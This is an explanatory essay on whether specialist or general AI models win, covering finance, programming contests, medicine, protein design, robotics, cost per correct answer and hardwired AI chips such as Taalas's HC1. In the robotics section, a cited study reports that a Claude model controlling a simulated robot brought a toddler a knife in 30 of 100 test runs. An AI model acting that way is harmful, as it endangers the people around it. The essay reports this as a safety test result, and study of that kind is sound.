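Comparing a specialist with the general model it was derived from removes most of these differences. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with questions about biomedical articles, giving each model the full text. It compared each pair with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The difference between the general model and its medical version was significant in only one pair, Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B.

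### Finance

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a specialist model with 50 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Its training dataset contained 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Training used 512 GPUs for about 53 days, which would cost about $1.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. BloombergGPT beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks.

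Later that year Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues tested general models on the same kinds of task in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* One test, ConvFinQA, consists of linked questions about a company's financial report, most of which need arithmetic. GPT-4 answered 76% correctly, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations.

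The contest between GPT-4 and Bloomberg's model was unfair. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much computation to train, and it may have seen some of the test questions, which were public. Still, the contest shows a disadvantage of training a specialist from scratch, since Bloomberg had to pay to teach its model reading and arithmetic as well as finance.

Companies that sell AI to financial firms now tend to connect a general model to financial data instead of training a new one. Anthropic has sold its general assistant this way since 2025. *Depth Over Breadth* recommends the same approach for invoices, and compares a model trained only on a company's own invoices to an alien who has seen the documents but knows no human language.

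### Competitive programming

OpenAI ran an unusually well-documented contest between its own models. The company took o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on programming problems to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this derived specialist, called o1-ioi, with o3, the next general model. Both also took simulated contests from the website Codeforces, all held after the models' training data ended:

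| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 99.8% |

Extra training raised the rating by 134 points, and a procedure that engineers designed by hand added the other 407. For the olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It then grouped the programs whose outputs agreed and scored the groups to choose which 50 to submit. It earned 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human field, compared with the 156 it would have earned by choosing 50 at random.

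OpenAI's o3 later scored 395.64 on the same six problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple solution and check its fast one against it, which replaced much of the hand-built procedure.

OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computation than o1, so this contest was between generations. It doesn't show that a specialist derived from o3 would have lost to o3. Nvidia researchers ran something closer to that comparison in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two general models of very different sizes, using solutions written by a third, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They kept the test problems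 out of the training data. The scores are for a single attempt at the problems of IOI 2025 and of ICPC 2025, a contest for university teams:

| Model | Weights used per fragment | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano (general) | 3 billion | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Nano-CC (derived specialist) | 3 billion | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra (general) | 55 billion | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Ultra-CC (derived specialist) | 55 billion | 50.7% | 57.4% |
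| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (general) | 49 billion | 56.8% | 69.6% |

Each specialist beat its parent, and on IOI the small specialist also beat the large general model. The small specialist improved on its parent by 27 points and the large one by 5, although the large one also had less extra training. Neither specialist matched the best general models. On IOI, GLM 5.2, an open general model, scored 66.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher, scored 55.3%.

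Hand-built procedures are also still in use. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with a better way of choosing among its programs, described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Ficek and colleagues raised Ultra-CC's score from 304 points to 502 through repeated rounds of writing, submitting and revising. They then prepared a version for IOI 2026 and ran it before the problems became public, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run. The study did not give any general model the same test, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms generalists.

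### Medicine

In 2023, a method called Medprompt removed much of the apparent advantage of medical training. It gave a general model well-chosen examples, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers to several reshuffled versions of each question. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recounts how the model, without medical training, matched or beat specialist medical models on the standard tests.

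*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., December 2025) compared three general models with two commercial tools that doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 test items. The general models outperformed both tools, and GPT-5 scored highest. However, the items came from a public collection of licensing-exam questions and from HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI. Some may therefore have been in the models' training data, and GPT-5, which OpenAI also developed, may have had a particular advantage.

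Half a year later, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. A panel of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote which. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's widest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources.

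There are also reasons to discount this result. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished. Doctors rated every system as more accurate when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's was the shorter in 83% of its comparisons. On HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. In another study, mentioned by Feng and colleagues, the general models won on questions from a hospital-style business version of ChatGPT. Each kind of product has won on questions from its own users, which suggests that doctors ask the two kinds different things.

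The comparison was also not strictly between models. Feng and colleagues identify OpenEvidence only by the date they queried it, and they attribute its lead to engineering and customisation. Much of that lead could come from good retrieval of medical literature, which a general model could also use.

Among models tested without such help, general ones lead on difficult text questions. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on questions too recent to be in their training data. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical specialist. MedGemma 27B, which Google derived from its general Gemma 3, scored 5.9%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model half its size, scored 15.4%. That gap makes it hard to accept the paper's case for medical training in smaller models, which rests on MedGemma scoring close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash.

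MedGemma does better when the task is narrower or involves images. On *PsychiatryBench* it averaged 78.5%, against 80.2% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific disorders. It trailed the leaders most on open-ended work such as writing treatment plans. On medical images it beat far larger general models, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. Its 4-billion-weight version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in that comparison.

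The smallest specialist in these contests was MacBERT, a language model with 0.1 billion weights. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that it sorted patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories better than the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because they fine-tuned MacBERT on the hospital's data and gave the other two models no examples. A few dozen examples in the prompt might have closed the gap, but Qwen would still need about 70 times as much arithmetic to read each request.

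### When one task helps or harms another

Whether breadth helps a model depends on what training for one task does to the others. The gradient, g, lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. For a small step taken for task A:

change in B's error ≈ −(step size) × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A positive sum means that practising A also improves B, which is called positive transfer. If the sum is negative, practising A makes B worse, which is the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn of.

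In a network with only two weights, the error gradients for tasks A and B might be g_A = (1, 2) and g_B = (1, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so a step of size 0.01 for A raises B's error by 0.03. The gradients match on the first weight and cancel on the second, so training on both tasks at once uses their sum, (2, 0), and reduces each error by 0.02. Two separate networks would each reduce their error by 0.05.

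Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues measured negative transfer in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020). They trained networks of the same size on different numbers of languages, then tested how accurately each classified whether one sentence followed from another. Average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Adding the first few languages helped those with little text of their own, but accuracy dropped as more languages shared the same weights. Enlarging the network recovered part of the loss.

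*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) reports positive transfer from program code to tasks that don't involve programming. Language models trained on both text and code scored up to 8.2% higher on natural-language reasoning and up to 4.2% higher on world knowledge than models trained on text alone.

Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. Conneau's result suggests that negative transfer weakens as networks grow, because they have more weights to divide among tasks, while tasks that need the same skill can still share it. This favours large general models, but small models have more to gain from specialising because their capacity is limited. The Nemotron results fit this pattern, although the two models' training differed too much to prove it.

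### Proteins, weather and chess

AlphaFold became known through CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no team can have trained on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far above every other team's score.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because the pair still has to fit. AlphaFold detects these paired changes by comparing a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. It learned to turn them into positions in space by training on well over 100,000 known structures. Very little of this data is in the text that language models are trained on.

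Breadth has nonetheless been useful within the field. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson and colleagues reported that it beat tools built for only one of those types of prediction. AlphaFold 3 is more general than a docking program, though still specialized compared with GPT-6.

Weather forecasting also relies on data that language models are rarely trained on. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained from scratch on 39 years of weather records, uses the state of the atmosphere at two moments to predict its state six hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast further. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) found GraphCast more accurate than the leading European simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on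 one TPU, while the simulation needed hours on a supercomputer. The European forecasting centre has run its own AI model alongside the simulation since February 2025.

GraphCast was tested against a physics program, not a general AI model. Testing it directly against a language model would make little sense, because each state of the atmosphere consists of about 236 million numbers. Even if each number took up only one word fragment, a prompt of a million fragments would hold less than 0.5% of a single state.

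Chess engines beat language models mainly on speed. Stockfish, the leading open engine, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and judges them with a small network, whereas a language model has to run billions of weights for each word it writes about a position. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player in history, and take this as evidence for specialisation. The example also shows how little specialisation can matter, since a general model that writes code can write such a program or run Stockfish.

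### GPT-6 as a protein designer

Designing a protein reverses AlphaFold's task, because the designer starts with what the protein should do and looks for a chain that will do it. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes OpenAI's first attempt, which used a specialist called GPT-4b micro. OpenAI derived it from a small version of a general model by training it mostly on protein data. In November 2026, OpenAI returned to the problem in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, this time with general models that used reasoning and ordinary code.

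GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Specialist models then worked out the amino acid sequences and screened the candidates, and a partner company made 322 of them. In the laboratory, 35 of these (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target. A report by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% that RFdiffusion, a specialist model for protein design, achieved in its original 2023 paper.

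The two percentages come from different experiments, and OpenAI notes that a hit rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs beforehand and what they count as binding. RFdiffusion is also no longer the strongest specialist method for comparison. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported hit rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target, for BindCraft, which uses AlphaFold 2 to search for designs. On the available evidence, the specialists still lead at producing binders.

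General models did better on other protein tasks. In a computer test of building a protein around a required fragment, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at fitting small molecules into proteins, while the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50%. It adds that memorised examples may have helped on some of the tests. GPT-6.2 also follows instructions in plain language, such as how many helices to include. It is still weaker than specialists at AlphaFold's task of predicting a full structure from a sequence.

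A general model and several specialist models produced the laboratory result together, with the general model proposing shapes and the specialists finishing and checking them. This is close to what Drexler expected of AI services, except that the coordinating model is very broad.

### Robots

Goldfeder and colleagues doubted that one AI could both fold laundry and match a specialist at proteins. Within days of the protein results, GPT-6.2 Astra took a test that included laundry. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted it in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

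GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 runs. In the laundry task, which involved loading the washing machine but no folding, no run ended with any laundry in the machine.

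No dedicated robot model took part, so the test shows how far general models have come but not whether they are ahead of dedicated ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks both kinds on one index that combines many benchmarks, and general models hold the first two places. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points ahead of π0, the best robot model of October 2024, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies in which GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, beat leading dedicated models at handling objects.

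Specialist models still beat general ones at some tasks. In October 2026, four general models competed against dedicated robot models on a simulated test called RoboColiseum, which the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) covered in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon in tasks with complex movements, such as opening doors and pouring.

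The language models in these contests control robots by writing code. Among 21 of them, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings, which is consistent with positive transfer from programming. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that OpenAI and other developers have begun training their general models specifically for robots. If so, part of the general models' lead comes from specialised training.

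Transfer to robots is also incomplete. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios but often misinterpreted their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations designed to expose such failures.

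### Causes with and without a hardware counterpart

The results have four main causes, and some contests have more than one:

| Cause | Examples | Counterpart in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| General models improved while the specialist stayed as it was | BloombergGPT, o1-ioi | A special-purpose chip overtaken by newer CPUs |
| The task needs data that general models lack | AlphaFold, GraphCast | None |
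| The specialist is cheaper or faster | MacBERT, Stockfish, Nano-CC | The usual reason for making a special-purpose chip |
| Skills learned on one task help with another | Code and reasoning, possibly robot control | None |

BloombergGPT and o1-ioi fit Thompson and Spanuth's account of chips well. Each had an early lead, or at least a respectable position, and a better-funded general product passed it within about a year. But Nvidia could build the next programming specialist from a newer general model in 2026, an option that doesn't exist in chip design.

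A CPU never loses to a special-purpose chip for lack of knowledge, since any chip can process any data that a program feeds it. Only trained models can have an advantage in data. A specialist model can lose that advantage when the developer of a general model obtains similar data and trains on it. MacBERT's advantage may last longer than AlphaFold's, because public protein structures are available to OpenAI as well as to Google DeepMind, while a hospital's own request categories are available to neither.

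The chip analogy breaks down most for positive transfer, since adding video circuits to a CPU doesn't make it faster at spreadsheets. Negative transfer resembles competition for space on a chip, but a developer can reduce it by enlarging the network or, as DeepSeek did, by training the skills separately.

### Cost per correct answer

A best-score table leaves out what each answer cost. When a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, the average cost of getting a right one is:

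cost per correct answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that succeed

This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In robotics, it shows that the best-performing model can still be poor value. Playground reports that the best general model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark with real robots. Each completed task costs about $115 in generated text and takes about 30 minutes, so an attempt costs roughly $11.50 and takes three minutes. If the model succeeded nine times in ten at the same price per attempt, the cost per completed task would fall to about $13. Easier tasks already cost less. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra pick out objects with a two-armed robot, and it succeeded 90% of the time at about $5 a run, or $5.56 per success. A conventional control program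 succeeded 30% of the time. Once written, such a program costs very little to run, so it might still be cheaper per success wherever failures do no harm.

In programming contests, where a judge checks each answer automatically, the small specialist Nano-CC does very well. It uses 3 billion weights for each token and solves 51.0% of the ICPC problems per attempt, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion and solves 69.6%. If both write equally long answers, Nano-CC needs about a twelfth as much arithmetic per solved problem. But retrying doesn't help it with problems beyond its ability, and solving those requires the larger model.

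Checking is rarely free outside programming. Suppose a medical specialist model costs $0.0002 per answer and is right 70% of the time, while a general model costs $0.10 and is right 90% of the time. If checking were free, a correct answer from the general model would cost almost 400 times as much as one from the specialist. But if a doctor has to spend $2 worth of time checking each answer, a correct answer costs $2.86 from the specialist and $2.33 from the general model. The specialist would have to be right about 86% of the time to match the general model's cost, and cutting its price to zero would make almost no difference.

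## Neural networks built permanently into chips

Retraining is cheap because a network's weights are usually data that the chip reads from memory, so a developer can replace them without changing the chip. Some chip designers give up this flexibility and build one network's weights into the circuit. A hardwired model goes out of date like any other special-purpose chip, so its gains in speed or energy efficiency have to be large enough to make up for that.

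### Reading the weights

To generate a word fragment, a chip has to read every weight that the model uses. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates the energy this takes for a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. Reading one bit from the memory in a phone or laptop takes about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the whole model takes:

14 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits × 20 × 10^−12 joules = 2.24 joules per fragment

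For a GPU with one-byte weights, the paper attributes 160 picojoules of the energy used in each multiplication to reading the weight from memory, 40 to moving data across the chip and only 1 to the multiplication itself. Hardwiring the weights removes the memory read and shortens the other data movements, which cuts the total from 201 picojoules to about 4.

Reading the weights from memory also takes time. If a model has 8 billion weights of half a byte each, a chip has to read 68 terabytes a second to generate 17,000 fragments of text a second for one user. That is about 20 times what an Nvidia H100 can read.

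A hardwired chip can also use simpler circuits. An ordinary multiplier has to handle any two numbers, but a circuit that only multiplies by 0.375 can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. In binary, dividing by four or eight shifts the digits, which takes wires but no logic. The circuit needs about 16 logic gates instead of 250.

The drawback of a hardwired chip is its size, because every weight needs its own circuitry, whereas a GPU uses the same multipliers for one weight after another. The paper demonstrates this with a tiny network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The hardwired version needed 15 times as much logic as the conventional one and did not fit on the chip.

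The 50-fold energy saving also assumes that the GPU reads each weight for only one user. If 64 users share each reading, the energy for reading memory falls from 160 picojoules to 2.5 per user, and the hardwired chip's advantage shrinks to about 11-fold. If they could also share the weight's movement across the chip, the GPU would need about 4 picojoules and the advantage would disappear. Hardwiring therefore saves the most energy when few people share a chip. It can also answer a single user much faster than a GPU can.

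### Taalas and AMD

The Toronto company Taalas, founded in 2023, introduced its first hardwired chip, the HC1, in February 2026. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Bajic, writes that the chip produces 17,000 fragments of text a second per user, nearly ten times as fast as the best existing system, while using a tenth of the power and costing a twentieth as much to build. These figures come from Taalas, which also ran the test of the Nvidia B200 GPU used in the comparison.

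Some of the design is secret, but The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes its main parts. TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6nm process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current equipment can print in one piece, and its card uses about 200 watts. Read-only memory holds the weights, and Bajic told the site that a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. Rewritable memory next to it holds the conversation text and adapters, so a customer can still fine-tune the model, but only as far as an adapter allows.

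Replacing the model means buying new chips, because the old ones remain tied to the old model, but it doesn't require a completely new design. Taalas changes only two of more than 100 layers and needs about two months to prepare the new version, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). An ordinary chip design takes about 18 months, so Taalas has removed much of the delay that usually makes special-purpose chips obsolete. But *Glasseek* retrained its search agent in less than three days, and the agent could run on GPUs already in service.

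Taalas also gave up some quality for the HC1's speed. It compressed the weights to three and six bits each, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The next version, HC2, will use four-bit weights, and Taalas is aiming for about 20 billion of them per chip. A model with a trillion weights would then need about 50 chips.

Speed for one user is also different from total output. By the memory formula, an H100 running an 8 GB model for 64 people could produce up to 26,800 fragments a second, or about 420 for each person. If 17,000 a second is the HC1's total output, the H100 could produce more text overall, but more slowly for each user. The HC1 is therefore most attractive for work that needs fast responses, such as a spoken conversation or an agent that takes hundreds of steps in sequence.

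On 6 August, the chip maker AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to about $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions.

AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reports that it was still unclear how three days after the purchase closed. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form. It suggests that AMD mainly wanted the engineers and their two-month design process, which could also help it adapt GPUs to particular customers. The price AMD paid is therefore weak evidence that fully hardwired models will sell.

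### A hardwired model with 120 billion weights

The HC1 holds a small model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to hardwire a much larger one, OpenAI's open general model GPT-oss 120B. If every weight had its own multiplier, the circuits would cover about 176,000 square millimetres on a 5nm process. They would fill more than 200 chips, each needing its own set of photomasks because its weights would be different. At about $30 million a set, the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

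Liu and colleagues reduce this by using the fact that a four-bit weight can have only 16 values. Many inputs therefore share the same weight, and the chip can add those inputs first and multiply once. Suppose the inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 4 and their weights are 2, 7, 2 and 7:

- **One multiplication per input:** 2×3 + 7×5 + 2×2 + 7×4 = 73
- **One multiplication per weight value:** 2×(3 + 2) + 7×(5 + 4) = 73

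In GPT-oss, a typical calculation of this kind has 2,880 inputs but needs only 16 multipliers, instead of one for each input. The weights exist only as wires that carry each input to the right group. This makes the circuits about 15 times as dense, and the model fits on 16 chips.

Sixteen separate mask sets would still cost about $480 million. But the wires that encode the weights are all in each chip's upper layers, where features are larger and masks cheaper, so the 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. Sharing reduces the cost of masks to about $65 million. Wafers, packaging, design tools and other expenses bring the estimated total for the first version to $184 million. A revision that changes only the weights would cost $44.3 million.

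Liu and colleagues estimate that the same method would cost $38 million for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The first estimate looks plausible, since Taalas had spent a total of $30 million by the time it introduced the HC1. However, all of these figures, including the chip's speed and power, come from a detailed layout and simulations rather than measurements of a built chip.

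The comparison with GPUs covers three years. Eight of the hardwired systems would produce 4.44 times as much text as 10,000 H100s, and would cost $186.2 million against $530.4 million. Their advantage in output per dollar is therefore:

4.44 × 530.4 / 186.2 = 12.65

Two yearly revisions would add $88.6 million, which reduces the advantage to 8.57-fold.

These ratios depend heavily on how much text a GPU produces. Liu and colleagues measured only 45 fragments a second from an H100. At half a byte per weight the model takes up about 60 GB, but it routes each fragment through only 4 of its 128 main groups of weights at a time, so a single user's fragment needs only a small part of that. The memory formula would allow an H100 several hundred fragments a second even for one user, which makes 45 a very low baseline. The hardwired system's output, by contrast, assumes up to 216 conversations at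 once. If each GPU also served several users and produced ten times as much text, the advantage would be a tenth as large:

| New weights during three years | H100 produces 45 fragments a second | H100 produces 450 fragments a second |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.65 | 1.27 |
| Every year | 8.57 | 0.86 |
| Every three months | 3.50 | 0.35 |

A ratio below 1 means the GPUs are cheaper. With the paper's own baseline, hardwiring is cheaper even if the model changes every three months, but with the more productive GPUs, it is cheaper only if the model stays the same for nearly the whole period.

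Different users need different groups of weights, so 64 users would together need most of the 60 GB at each step. Even if an H100 had to read all 60 GB each time, the memory formula would allow it to generate about 3,600 fragments a second. At that rate, the $186 million would pay for enough GPUs to generate about a trillion fragments a day. The hardwired version would need at least that much demand for one unchanged model. A service with a billion users could reach that demand if each user received about 1,000 fragments a day, but few other services could.

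Hardwiring also leaves some data movement in place. To write the next fragment, a language model reads the intermediate results it stored for the earlier text. These differ for every conversation, so nobody can build them into a chip. In Liu and colleagues' design, the hardwired weights take up 69% of each chip but use only 25% of the power. Most of the remaining power is used to store and process the conversation and to communicate between chips. The tests used conversations of about 2,000 fragments, and the weights would account for an even smaller share of the work in longer ones.

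### Hardwired chips for personal devices

A laptop or phone has only one user, so it cannot spread each reading of the weights over many people. This is the market that *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* has in mind. Its chip would hold the weights and leave the memory of the conversation to the laptop's own processor. The paper uses an old 28nm process and estimates the cost of each device for two models:

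| Devices made | 1.1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $314 | $415 |
| 100,000 | $89 | $190 |
| 1,000,000 | $66 | $167 |

The price falls only because more units share the cost of the masks, and the estimates leave out engineering costs. If the total fixed cost were $30 million, Thompson and Spanuth's figure for an older process, the smaller device would cost about $3,060 each at 10,000 units and $94 each at a million. A phone maker could sell enough devices to justify the fixed cost, but a hospital ordering a chip for its own specialist model could not.

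The device is also only a design, apart from small tests on an FPGA. With the laptop's processor handling the conversation, it would produce 10 to 20 fragments a second, so its advantage would be low power rather than speed. The chip would use 1 to 3 watts, and the whole system would use 7 to 12.

Hardwiring would also make a private model harder to steal. Someone with access to a server can copy a model's weights in under an hour, but the paper estimates that recovering them from a 28nm chip would take three to six months and cost more than $50,000. For the same reason, the model's owner would have to pay for another chip to make another copy.

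### A general model on a special-purpose chip

A network built permanently into a chip used to be limited to one task. If a hospital had built MacBERT into a chip to sort patients' requests, the chip could have done only that. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that general models have made fixed hardware more sensible, because the same network can now do many jobs with little or no further training. The HC1 can run only one set of weights, but it can use them to translate a letter, write a program or summarise a report. The user chooses the task with a prompt, much as Intel's customers used software to adapt the 4004 to different products.

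A general model makes it easier to specialise the chip beneath it, because demand for translation, programming and every other task the model can do counts towards the volume of a single chip design. Specialist models can instead run on GPUs that many other customers also buy. Building a specialist model into a hardwired chip is expensive, because revenue from one task has to cover the cost of the masks, the design and every later revision. It could still make sense for a task with very high volume, such as recognising speech in cars.

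The HC1 fits the analogy between chips and models poorly, because it is about as specialised as a chip can be, yet its model is a generalist. Its speed is good evidence for special-purpose hardware but not for specialist models. If hardwiring became common, it might help generalists, because only widely used models would have the volume to get the cheapest hardware. Specialists could share some of this benefit through adapters if the hardwired base model already had most of the skills and facts they needed.

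Wright and colleagues propose taking specialisation much further by using a material's physical behaviour to do the calculation. In one of their examples, light passes through a block of glass whose fine internal structure encodes the weights, and detectors on the far side read the result. Such a device could in principle avoid moving intermediate results as well as weights. They suggest it might also hold far larger models than today's. A conventional computer reading a trillion bits a second would need about 90 days to read a model with 10^18 one-byte weights once. The proposal rests on rough calculations, and nobody yet knows how to train a network of that size.

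### How long a model stays worth using

Hardwiring would be a poor investment for most uses if a new model came out every few months. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* says its chips are unsuitable for models that change monthly and best for those that change every one or two years. It admits that even a one- or two-year cycle may be too slow, since Llama 3.1 followed Llama 3 after three months. Wright and colleagues assume roughly one release a year. The Next Platform argued in February 2026 that major releases were becoming less frequent, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in June and GPT-6.2 in November.

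Falling prices would limit a hardwired model's life even if its answers remained good enough. Suppose it starts out twenty times cheaper than the same quality on GPUs, as Taalas claims for the cost of building its system. If the price of that quality on GPUs falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the advantage lasts:

T = ln(20)/r = 1.3 to 1.9 years

Making a new version takes two months, about a tenth of that time. A data centre could then replace the chip, but the owner of a car or household robot would expect it to last much longer.

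Hardwiring would do better if models became good enough to keep for years. A device that translates menus or controls a dishwasher doesn't need to prove new theorems, and once its answers are reliable, speed and power use matter more to its owner than the next model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* compares such a model to the long-term support versions of operating systems, which companies keep using while newer ones appear. The price formula also omits an advantage of installed chips, which is that their owners have already paid for them. A newer system has to cost less in total than the electricity and upkeep of the old one.

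### AI-assisted chip design

AI could narrow the gap between retraining and fabrication by making chips cheaper to design. The best evidence so far is of faster design, since OpenAI used AI to help design its first chip in nine months, about half the usual time. In July 2026, the design-software company Synopsys and Microsoft introduced AI agents that carry out much of the design process, and AMD is evaluating them for its next products. Futurum argues that such tools are making the cost of starting a chip design collapse, but gives no cost figures. As recently as April, industry sources put the cost of an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars.

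Taalas is a more concrete example of low fixed cost, since it developed its first product with 24 people and $30 million. Its software turns trained weights into a chip layout ready for manufacture. But most of the chip repeats the same basic circuit, and designing a processor with many different parts would be much harder to automate.

Even if design were free, the physical costs would remain. Liu and colleagues estimate that changing the weights would cost $44.3 million, with $36.9 million going to masks and much of the rest to wafers, testing and packaging. AI designers could do little to reduce these costs. The masks alone would cost about 10,000 times as much as the computing that retrained the *Glasseek* search agent. Taalas should pay much less because it changes fewer layers and uses an older process, but it still has to manufacture a new chip for every customer who wants the new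 model.

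## Whether the bitter lesson contradicts the history of hardware

Since the mid-2000s, special-purpose chips have taken over work from general-purpose ones, while in AI research, general methods have replaced programs that experts built for a single problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the second trend the "bitter lesson", and people often cite it as a reason to expect general models to win. Chips and AI appear to have moved in opposite directions, which would make the history of chips the wrong precedent for AI.

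### Sutton's thesis

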